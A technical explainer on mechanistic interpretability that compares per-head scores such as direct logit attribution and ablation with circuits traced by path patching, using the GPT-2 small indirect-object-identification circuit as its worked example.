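# When a per-head contribution score can stand in for a circuit in a transformer

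## Head scores and circuits

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each possible next token a number called a logit; the higher the logit, the more probable the token. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads, which copy information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

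Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does by its internal workings. They often start by giving each head a head score, a single number for how much it contributes to some output. Proposing a circuit is a stronger claim than ranking heads by score, because a circuit specifies a set of components and the connections between them. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervention, which means deliberately changing the running model. The top-ranked heads are sometimes the same as the heads in the circuit, depending on what the score measures and how the heads interact.

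### How an attention head works

The model holds a vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. In GPT-2 small, this vector is 768 numbers long. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each head and MLP then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it.

Take one head at position i. It multiplies the vector at i by a query matrix Q, and the vectors at i and at every earlier position by a key matrix K. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension (64 in GPT-2 small), measures how well the two match. A softmax function turns these matches into attention weights A(i,j), which are positive and sum to one. The head also multiplies each vector x(j) by a value matrix V, takes the average of the results weighted by attention, and multiplies that average by an output matrix O. The outcome is the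 head's write at position i, summed over the positions j:

a(i) = Σ A(i,j) · O V x(j)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two features of this arithmetic. First, the query and key matrices determine where a head reads information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it writes once it attends there, so researchers can study the two halves separately. Second, the heads in a layer work independently, and without this independence a score for a single head would have no clear meaning. Software usually stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one output matrix, but this is the same as giving each head its own block of that matrix and adding up the outputs.

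A head can change where a head in a later layer attends or what it copies, because the later head computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that already contains the earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues found such a pair in small two-layer models without MLPs. The later head, an induction head, continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the induction head attends to B and raises B's logit. It can find B because a first-layer head, which attends to the previous token, has written information about A at B's position, and that information enters the induction head's keys. The first-layer head may not change B's logit directly, but the prediction still depends on that head.

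### Direct logit attribution

Because every component adds to the residual stream, the final vector at the last position is the sum of the initial encoding x(0), the writes a(h) of all heads, and the writes m(l) of all MLPs. To get logits, the model normalises this vector and takes its dot product with a vector u(y) for each token y in the vocabulary.

Normalisation is the one awkward step. In GPT-2 it subtracts the mean of the vector, divides by a scale s that measures how spread out the entries are, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. All of this except the division by s is a fixed operation, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and researchers can fold it into the vectors u(y) and a constant. What remains is

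logit(y) = u(y) · [x(0) + Σ a(h) + Σ m(l)] / s + constant

Most studies look at a logit difference, the logit of the right token minus that of a chosen wrong one. Direct logit attribution (DLA) is the part of it that comes straight from one component's write:

DLA(h) = [u(right) − u(wrong)] · a(h) / s

Suppose the right token leads by 3 logits. DLA might assign +2 to one head, +1.5 to an MLP and −0.5 to everything else together. A head's score can also be negative, which means the head reduces the right token's lead.

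The scale s depends on the whole vector, so removing a head changes s and therefore every other component's contribution. The usual remedy is to hold s at its value in the intact model, with nothing ablated or patched; *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) applies DLA in this form. With s fixed, the contributions add up, but they describe only one run of the model and don't predict what removing a head would do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) instead left the final normalisation out of their projections in *Interpretability in the Wild*, after finding that including it was complicated and gave similar results. The direct-path score in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts from a linear approximation to the normalisation and then drops the correction term. DLA values from different papers are therefore not always on the same scale.

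Attention heads can also contribute only a small part of the logits. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a preprint on transformers that classify elliptic curves, applied direct logit attribution (DLA) to 50 models and found that all attention heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits. The layer 1 MLP contributed 7.5 times as much as an individual head, so a ranking of heads alone would have missed the main contributor.

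DLA measures a head's direct effect, which is the effect of its own write on the output. The total effect also includes the effects of that write through every later component that responds to it. For the first-layer head in the induction example, the direct effect can be close to zero while the total effect is large.

### Families of head score

Researchers have devised many head scores, but most of them belong to one of five families, and each family answers a different question.

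| Family | How researchers compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-based | Average the head's attention weight on a chosen kind of token | Where does this head attend? |
| Weight-based | Analyse the head's matrices, with no prompt at all | What could this head copy, and which later heads could read its write? |
| DLA | Project the head's write onto the right-minus-wrong direction, with the scale fixed | How far does this write push the output directly? |
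| Single-head ablation | Replace the head's output, run the model again and take the change | How much does the output change when only this head is missing? |
| Gradient approximation | Multiply the gradient of the output at the head by the change an intervention would make there | Roughly how much would the output change, going by the local slope? |

Attention-based and weight-based scores are structural summaries, which describe a head without intervening on the model. A typical example is the prefix-matching score for induction heads, which measures how much a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) calls this score observational and pairs it with an ablation score, which is the drop in the correct token's logit when the head's output is set to zero. A head could have a high prefix-matching score and a low ablation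 score if it attends to the right token but its output does little to raise the correct token's logit.

Some weight-based scores apply to pairs of heads. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues multiplies a matrix of an earlier head by a matrix of a later one and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two factors. Turning these pair scores into a score for a single head requires adding them up or picking from them, which loses the information about which head feeds which.

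*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) notes that ablation requires a separate run for every head. That comes to 144 runs per set of prompts for GPT-2 small and far more for a large model. A gradient method needs only one backward pass to cover all heads, but the gradient can be misleading. Elhage and colleagues describe an induction head that puts nearly all its attention on one token. The softmax is then saturated, so small changes to the keys barely affect it, and the gradient attributes little to the earlier token on which the match depends. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a preprint that uses a gradient method, no single component held more than 0.1% of the total attribution. The researchers took this as a sign that the circuit is diffuse, and they used the ranking to choose where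 to look next, not to identify the circuit definitively.

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) ranks the methods in much the same order. It classes scores based on magnitude or on projection onto the vocabulary, the family that includes DLA, as mainly correlational. It places gradient methods in the middle and ranks patching and circuit discovery highest for causal support, though they take the most compute.

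### Circuits and the interventions that test them

A model's computation is a graph in which information flows one way, from the input tokens to the logits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of this graph that accounts for a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, or smaller units inside them, and its edges are the connections that carry information between them. Under this definition a circuit is a hypothesis, and testing it requires interventions, three of which are standard.

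Ablation replaces a component's output and measures what changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and used the head's average over a set of reference prompts instead. Mean ablation removes only what varies across those prompts, so its effect depends on which prompts are chosen. If every reference prompt repeats a name, for example, the average still contains the information that a name was repeated. The head's output can also be replaced with its output on another input.

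Activation patching needs two prompts, a clean one on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted one that differs in some relevant detail. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, swaps in one activation from the clean run and lets everything downstream respond. The usual measure is the share of the logit difference that comes back:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means the swap restored nothing, and 1 means it restored everything. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can also fall below 0 or exceed 1, and that it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions of patching that often go unstated, including that the swap does not activate a parallel route that was inactive in the intact model.

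Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, swaps in a head's activation from another prompt only along chosen paths, for example from one head to the queries of one later head, and leaves that head's other connections unchanged. This makes it the intervention for testing an edge. When Wang and colleagues measure a head's "direct" effect on the logits, they block paths through other heads but allow paths through MLPs. DLA excludes both, so the two measures can differ for the same head even when both are correct.

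### When a circuit passes

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, which later work has largely kept. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well alone as the full model does, meaning that the performance difference |F(M) − F(C)| between the model M and the circuit C is small. Faithfulness in this technical sense does not show that the explanation is true in every respect. For example, if a model has two identical routes to the same answer and either is enough, a circuit that contains only one route is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism.

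A completeness test can detect when a circuit omits a redundant route. For every subset K of the circuit C, the circuit and the full model M should perform about equally well after K is removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. Suppose the model has two routes that can each do the task, and the circuit contains only one. If K is that route, removing it leaves the circuit empty, so the circuit fails while the model still works through the other route, and the difference is large. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, so in practice researchers test a sample.

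Minimality requires every node in the circuit to be necessary. For each node v, there should be some set K of other nodes in the circuit such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed: |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is high. Removing K first accounts for redundancy, because in a circuit with both routes, removing a node from one changes nothing until the other is disabled.

Barez and colleagues express similar ideas as ratios. Sufficiency is the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit is active, and necessity is the share lost when only the circuit is ablated. As a control for both, they run the same test on random sets of components of the same size, since disturbing any 26 heads will probably lower performance somewhat.

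### Four claims a head score may have to support

Papers use head scores to support at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence. A score that settles one claim can provide no evidence about the others, so it makes sense to judge every family of scores against all four.

The most modest claim is that this head matters. This is a causal claim, and it holds only for certain prompts, a certain measure of the output and a certain kind of replacement. An ablation score tests it directly. DLA and the structural summaries do so only if they match the effects measured by intervention. Barez and colleagues suggest checking this by correlating the scores with the measured effects and by computing the average error between them. (They call this property attribution faithfulness, which is different from circuit faithfulness.) The two checks can disagree, because a score may rank the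 heads correctly and still be far off on the size of each effect. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), a preprint that proposes its own contribution score, warns that components in the first layer received high credit on all sorts of prompts, and that high credit did not mean the model needed them for the task.

A list of individually important heads does not establish that these heads are the components involved, because that is a claim about the whole set. In the model with two routes, ablating either one leaves the output unchanged. If each route is a single head, both heads get an ablation score of zero and neither appears in the ranking, even though the model fails when both are removed. The claim therefore needs tests of the whole set, for completeness as well as faithfulness. Even a successful test has limits. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi,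 Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that if ablating a circuit changes the behaviour, this establishes an effect for that ablation on those prompts, but does not yet show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

A circuit also specifies how heads are connected. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. The earlier head can feed the later head's queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 possible connections. One score per head, 144 in total, is not enough to determine which of these connections the model uses. Weight-based scores for pairs of heads can help identify candidate connections, but path patching is needed to show that a connection carries relevant information on the prompts being studied.

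The most ambitious claim about a head is that it performs a specific computation, such as copying a name or detecting a repeated word. A score measures only how much a head contributes, and two heads with the same score may do unrelated jobs. Researchers can gather evidence about a head's job by changing one piece of information at a time, patching the head, and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Even then, an intervention that steers the output may not reveal the computation that the unmodified model performs, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) stresses for a different kind of component. Identifying a head as a familiar type doesn't establish what it does either. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small for picking out the indirect object of a sentence, the induction heads mainly pass on the position of a repeated name,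 rather than doing the job they are known for.

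## A circuit traced path by path in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The missing word is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues traced the heads that perform it, and their circuit has become a standard test case for new interpretability methods.

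The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit does roughly the same. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name.

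### The tracing procedure

The search starts at the output and works backwards. At each stage the researchers choose a receiver and test every earlier head as a possible sender. The receiver is the logits to begin with, and later the queries, keys or values of heads they have already found. Path patching tests one sender in three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "Anna and Tom went to the store; Kate gave a drink to". Record what every component writes in each run.
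2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the three-name version and every other head held at its original output. Record what now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it respond. The change in the logit difference measures the connection.

Holding the other heads fixed prevents a patch's effect from passing through a third head. The three-name version keeps the grammar of the sentence but repeats no name, so patching a connection the task depends on should lower the logit difference. Each effect is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

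### From the logits to the name movers

With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers have a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowers the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raises it. (The number before the point is the layer and the number after it is the head, both counted from zero.)

Wang and colleagues call heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 name movers. At the final "to", these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name on average. The more attention they put on a name, the more their output raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and applied each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that position. They then converted the result to logits. For each name mover,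 the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are the negative name movers. They attend to names in the same way as the name movers, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. They pass the copying test 98% of the time when the sign of their output is reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. These heads work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong, but they did not test this.

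At this stage DLA and path patching agree because both measure a head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through other heads. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, applies DLA to eight prompts with a mean logit difference of 3.55. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 have large positive values, and 10.7 and 11.10 have large negative ones. Head 10.7 has a DLA of about −1.9, which means that it alone makes the wrong name about seven times as likely.

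### What steers the name movers

A name mover copies whatever it attends to, so the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on where it attends. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of this attention in the name movers' queries, which the model computes at the final "to". The keys were a less likely cause, since "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain anything about the later repetition.

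Path patching to the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. From the final "to", they put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". When the researchers patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The four are called S-inhibition heads because they inhibit the name movers' attention to the subject, S.

These heads could tell the name movers which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers built prompts in which the name information, the position information or both pointed the wrong way, and patched in the four heads' outputs from those prompts. Inverting the name information alone reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Inverting the position information alone reduced it to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John", and inverting both took it to −3.16. A simple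 sum fits all the combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it is inverted. T works the same way for the name, and is 0 when the name is random. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. The position information is probably relative, such as the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because adding words at the start of the prompt left the logit difference almost unchanged.

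*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a preprint that breaks weight matrices into small interpretable parts, found that the negative name mover 11.10 also relies on this steering. The strongest contributions to its query came from head 8.6, and ablation confirmed that 11.10's attention pattern depended on the parts of the query that receive them. Heads with opposite effects on the answer therefore share some upstream components.

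### Where the steering information comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so some earlier head must have written that position into the residual stream at the second "John". Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver and found four senders. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John".

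Both kinds of head pass on position and hardly anything about the name. Patching in their outputs from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from prompts with different names but the same positions produced less than 8% of that fall.

Three more heads had an effect through the S-inhibition heads' keys, though the keys mattered less than the values. Head 0.10 resembles a duplicate-token head, and heads 5.8 and 5.9 resemble induction heads, but all three spread their attention more widely. No head had a significant effect through the S-inhibition heads' queries.

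The last receiver was the induction heads' keys at "went". Two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, feed these keys by attending from "went" back to "John" and writing information about "John" at the "went" position, as in the usual induction mechanism.

Heads 2.2 and 4.11 first mark "went" as the token after "John". At the second "John", the induction and duplicate-token heads pick up the position of the first. The S-inhibition heads carry this to the final "to" and change the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it. The TransformerLens replication supports this order. Patching the whole residual stream one position at a time showed that the decisive information sits at the second "John" in the early layers and moves to the final token in layers 7 and 8, which contain the four S-inhibition heads.

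The circuit's remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which do little in the intact model but take over much of the copying when a researcher removes the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports a combined DLA of only +0.57 for all eight in the intact model.

### Results on the three criteria

The full circuit has 26 heads. Most are part of it only at particular token positions, and the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over three-name prompts.

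On faithfulness, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46.

The completeness results were mixed. The circuit and the full model differed little when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or one whole class, from both. A greedy search, which added heads to the removed set one at a time to maximize the difference, found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One set from the search consisted of the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, the induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and the previous-token head 2.2. Because such sets mix several classes, it is hard to tell from them what the circuit lacks.

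Every head passed the minimality test, though some only barely. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 had the smallest effect, 0.04, which is just over 1% of the full model's logit difference.

They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three more diffuse heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so someone judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred the circuit with half the heads. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because the full model then did much better than it did. The greedy search, however, found similarly large differences for both circuits.

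All these results depend on the MLPs, which the researchers left in place. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how heads move information between tokens, but little of what the MLPs do to that information.

### Head scores beside the circuit

The last column of the table gives the largest effect that Wang and colleagues report for any one head in the class in their minimality test. The effect is the change in the circuit's logit difference when they removed that head after removing a chosen set of others.

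| Class and heads | Attends from → to | Passes on | DLA in the intact model | Largest effect of removing one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" → "Mary" | The name, to the logits | Strongly positive for 9.6 and 9.9 | −0.36 (9.9) |
| Negative name movers: 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" → "Mary" | The name with its sign reversed, to the logits | Strongly negative; about −1.9 for 10.7 | +0.94 (10.7) |
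| Backup name movers: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" → names, in varying proportions | Mostly names, to the logits | +0.57 for all eight together | −0.42 (11.2) |
| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" → second "John" | Position and name to avoid, to the name movers' queries | Not among the large values | −0.77 (8.10) |
| Induction: 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" → "went" | Position of the first "John", to the S-inhibition heads | None from this position | −1.15 (5.5) |
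| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" → first "John" | Position of the first "John", to the S-inhibition heads | None from this position | −1.30 (0.1) |
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | Information about "John", to the induction heads' keys | None from this position | −0.97 (4.11) |

DLA finds little beyond the heads at the end of the circuit. Ranking heads from most positive to most negative would put the negative name movers last, although they belong to the circuit, so a researcher has to rank by absolute value to find them. Even then, the 13 S-inhibition, induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads would be missing or far down the list.

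For nine of those 13 heads, this happens because DLA counts only what a head writes at the final token. The induction and duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", and the previous-token heads act at "went". Their output reaches the final "to" only if another head moves it there, so it adds nothing to their own DLA, however much the prediction depends on it. The other four, the S-inhibition heads, do write at the final "to", but they mainly change where the name movers attend, which their DLA does not measure. A larger sample of prompts would not fix either problem.

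Heads 0.1 and 5.5 have the largest effects in the last column, and neither contributes through the direct path. These effects can't be properly ranked, because the researchers removed a different set of other heads before testing each one. Their baseline for the whole circuit is also lower in this test, at 2.62, than the roughly 3.1 implied by the faithfulness result. Still, a high DLA doesn't guarantee a large effect in this test. Head 9.6 has one of the two highest DLA values in the model, but removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

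A head's score also depends on the prompt. On a repeated block of random tokens, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among the 20 heads that contribute most to the next token. There they do the copying that induction heads are named for, and their output reaches the logits directly.

### What the paths added

Single-head ablation measures a head's total effect, so it could pick up some of the heads that DLA misses, but it would still give only a list of heads. Likewise, according to TransformerLens, activation patching of single components shows which parts matter but not how they connect.

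Path patching showed which of a head's inputs each connection uses. *Every Component Is a Lookup* later recovered the same structure without patching, by dividing each head's contribution among the earlier components that feed its queries, keys and values. Over 100 prompts, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the name movers' queries but 10 among the inputs to their keys, a difference that a single score per head can't express. The induction heads and the duplicate-token head 3.0 ranked highest among the inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous-token heads had a median rank of 3 among the inputs to the induction heads' keys. On three-name prompts, where the task is absent, the heads that Wang and colleagues had named dropped out of these rankings much more often than other heads did. However, the preprint's main comparison excluded layer 0,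 which contains two of the three duplicate-token heads.

The same sender can have opposite effects through different inputs to the receiving heads. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values but work against it through their keys. A single score for each duplicate-token head would add the two effects and wouldn't show that they are opposed.

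Path patching does not show what information a connection carries. Wang and colleagues inferred that from prompts with altered names and positions. They did not check the weights to confirm that the duplicate-token heads copy positions, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### Prompts that repeat both names

If the circuit works by ruling out repeated names, it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, which repeats "Mary" as well. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the wrong name got the higher logit 23% of the time. In a matched control, the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead of "Mary", and the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

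They had tested only the full model on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit, using 200 prompts of each type, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
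| Right name once, wrong name twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit outperformed the full model on prompts where it should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", because no other position had mattered on the original prompts. To isolate the circuit, the researchers ablated the routes through these heads from every other token, including the second "Mary". The circuit therefore never received the information that "Mary" was repeated too, so it steered away from "John" every time.

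Head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the second "John", and say the full model does not solve the task this way. More generally, the choice of what to ablate can supply part of the answer, and faithfulness scores are sensitive to such choices.

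They then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. Both new circuits contained all the heads of the original one and added connections from the extra tokens. The overlap in connections was 92% when both names occurred twice and 85% when the right name occurred three times. The set of heads generalised well, but the connections between them had to change, and a list of heads would not have shown that change.

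### Circuits that differ between prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the right name first, as in "Mary and John", and prompts with it second. The preprint *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts from heads that directly affect the answer and works backwards through attention.

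To trace why a head attends from one token to another, ACC++ splits the residual stream at each of the two tokens into the contributions of earlier components. It then splits these contributions into the separate directions along which the head's query and key matrices compare tokens. A gradient method ranks the resulting pieces by their contribution to the attention weight, and ACC++ removes them in order, starting with the largest contribution, until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed pieces as the signals behind the attention and continues the search from the heads that produced them. The method needs only the activations from a single run of the model, with no second prompt for comparison.

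In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names, while the wording of the sentence had little effect. Much of the difference between the groups came from name mover head 9.9, which belongs to the circuit in both groups but receives very different signals from earlier heads.

In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that the preprint labels "second item in a parallel pair". The S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and the match draws head 9.9's attention to "Kelly". This mechanism can't work for "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct name comes first. On such prompts, the signals reaching 9.9 involve broader cues, such as whether a token repeats or mirrors an earlier part of the sentence.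 Head 9.9 copies the correct name in both cases, so its DLA could be much the same even though different mechanisms direct it.

This evidence is weaker than path patching in some respects. ACC++ selects signals by their calculated effect on attention, not by their effect on the answer. Franco and colleagues did ablate some of the signals, and often found a measurable effect on the task. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their description fitted.

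The split by name order does not hold in every model either. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by sentence wording instead. In mGPT, a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues found that prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

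## Theory: when a head's score equals its causal effect

In the circuit for indirect object identification, the heads that write the answer had high DLA scores, while the 13 heads that influence them had scores near zero. The arithmetic of the residual stream explains why. It also shows that a head's DLA exactly equals the effect of zero-ablating it if the ablation changes neither the normalisation scale nor the output of any later component, and both measures use the same reference point.

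### The gap between DLA and ablation

Let L be the intact model's logit difference without its constant term, so that L is the sum of all components' direct contributions. Now set the write of head h to zero and run the model again. The head's own contribution, DLA(h), disappears. Later components may write something different because their input has changed, and R(h) stands for the total change in their direct contributions, measured with the old scale. The final vector also has a different spread, so the model divides by a new scale s′ instead of s. The new logit difference is

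L′ = (s/s′) · [L − DLA(h) + R(h)]

and the effect of the ablation is the drop from L to L′:

effect(h) = (s/s′) · [DLA(h) − R(h)] − (s/s′ − 1) · L

If the scale does not change, s/s′ is 1 and the last term vanishes, which leaves

effect(h) = DLA(h) − R(h)

If R(h) is also zero, the two measures agree exactly. Earlier components and the other heads in the same layer don't affect this, because information only flows forward, so they never receive what the head writes.

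These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if one later component gains 1 and another loses 1, R(h) is zero even though both responded. The score then equals the causal effect by coincidence, and there is little reason to expect the same on the next prompt.

### A fixed normalisation scale

Removing a head nearly always changes the scale a little. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the formula above for the case where only the final normalisation comes after the head. They also explained that the scale tends to fall because components often write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the residual vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, which makes the remaining contributions larger.

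A small change in scale can matter because it multiplies the whole output. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it directly. If s/s′ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 1.02 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.31. If s/s′ is 1.06, removing it raises the logit by 0.07, so a helpful head appears slightly harmful. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

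Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in DLA from assuming a fixed scale. They subtracted one head's output from the final residual vector in GPT-2 small and normalised the result again, leaving all other components unchanged. The resulting change in the correct token's logit gives the head's true direct effect. Over 1,000 text sequences, DLA differed from this effect by an average of 49% of the effect's typical size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

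The researchers then fine-tuned the model while replacing the varying scale with a fixed average, one normalisation layer at a time. The resulting model had an error of zero, which follows from the algebra. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning and its normalisation intact had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the improvement.

The 49% error is in size, so DLA could still rank the heads in roughly the right order. The figure also applies to single logits. The rescaling term grows with the quantity being measured, so it may affect a difference between two logits less.

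Fixing the scale only helps with the direct path. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, a gradient approximation to activation patching, on the residual stream for 480 indirect-object prompts. It was no more accurate in the model without normalisation than in the model with it, and they concluded that other nonlinearities in the transformer probably limit its accuracy. Removing normalisation leaves the attention softmax and the MLPs in place, and both are nonlinear.

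### No response from later components

The condition R(h) = 0 is much harder to meet. In GPT-2, each layer runs its heads before its MLP, so even a head in the last layer feeds that layer's MLP. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee the condition for any of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The condition can still hold approximately if the MLP's contribution to the logit difference hardly depends on the head.

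In Pythia models, unlike in GPT-2, the heads and MLP in each layer read the same input in parallel, so a last-layer head's output goes only to the final normalisation. For these heads, DLA and zero-ablation can differ only because of the normalisation scale. A result about last-layer heads in Pythia may therefore not carry over to GPT-2.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* describes the errors in its direct-path score in much the same terms. A later head can amplify or cancel a write, and cancellation can even give the score the wrong sign. An MLP can also turn a write with no component along the answer direction into output that has one, and projecting the original write cannot detect this. The preprint describes normalisation as the mildest problem, since dividing every head's write by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. This is true within a single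 run, but ablating different heads changes the scale by different amounts, which can change the ranking by effect.

Heads that write only at earlier token positions, such as the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit, have their whole effect through R(h). *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a general pattern in which components at the end of a circuit have large direct effects and components inside it have large indirect ones.

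### The same reference point

DLA compares a head's write with no write at all, and so does zero-ablation. Other ablations use a different baseline. If a replacement ã takes the place of the head's write a, and the scale and all other components stay fixed, the effect becomes

[u(right) − u(wrong)] · (a − ã) / s

McGrath and colleagues derived this result for whole attention layers, and it also holds for heads. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference on one prompt and 1.5 on average over the reference prompts. Its DLA is 2, but mean ablation removes only 0.5, even if later components' outputs do not change. Both numbers are correct, and a researcher can make them comparable by subtracting the average write before projecting, so that DLA also measures the departure from the average. This correction is small when the replacement comes from unrelated text because, as Rushing and Nanda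 note, such a replacement usually has a direct effect close to zero on the token in question.

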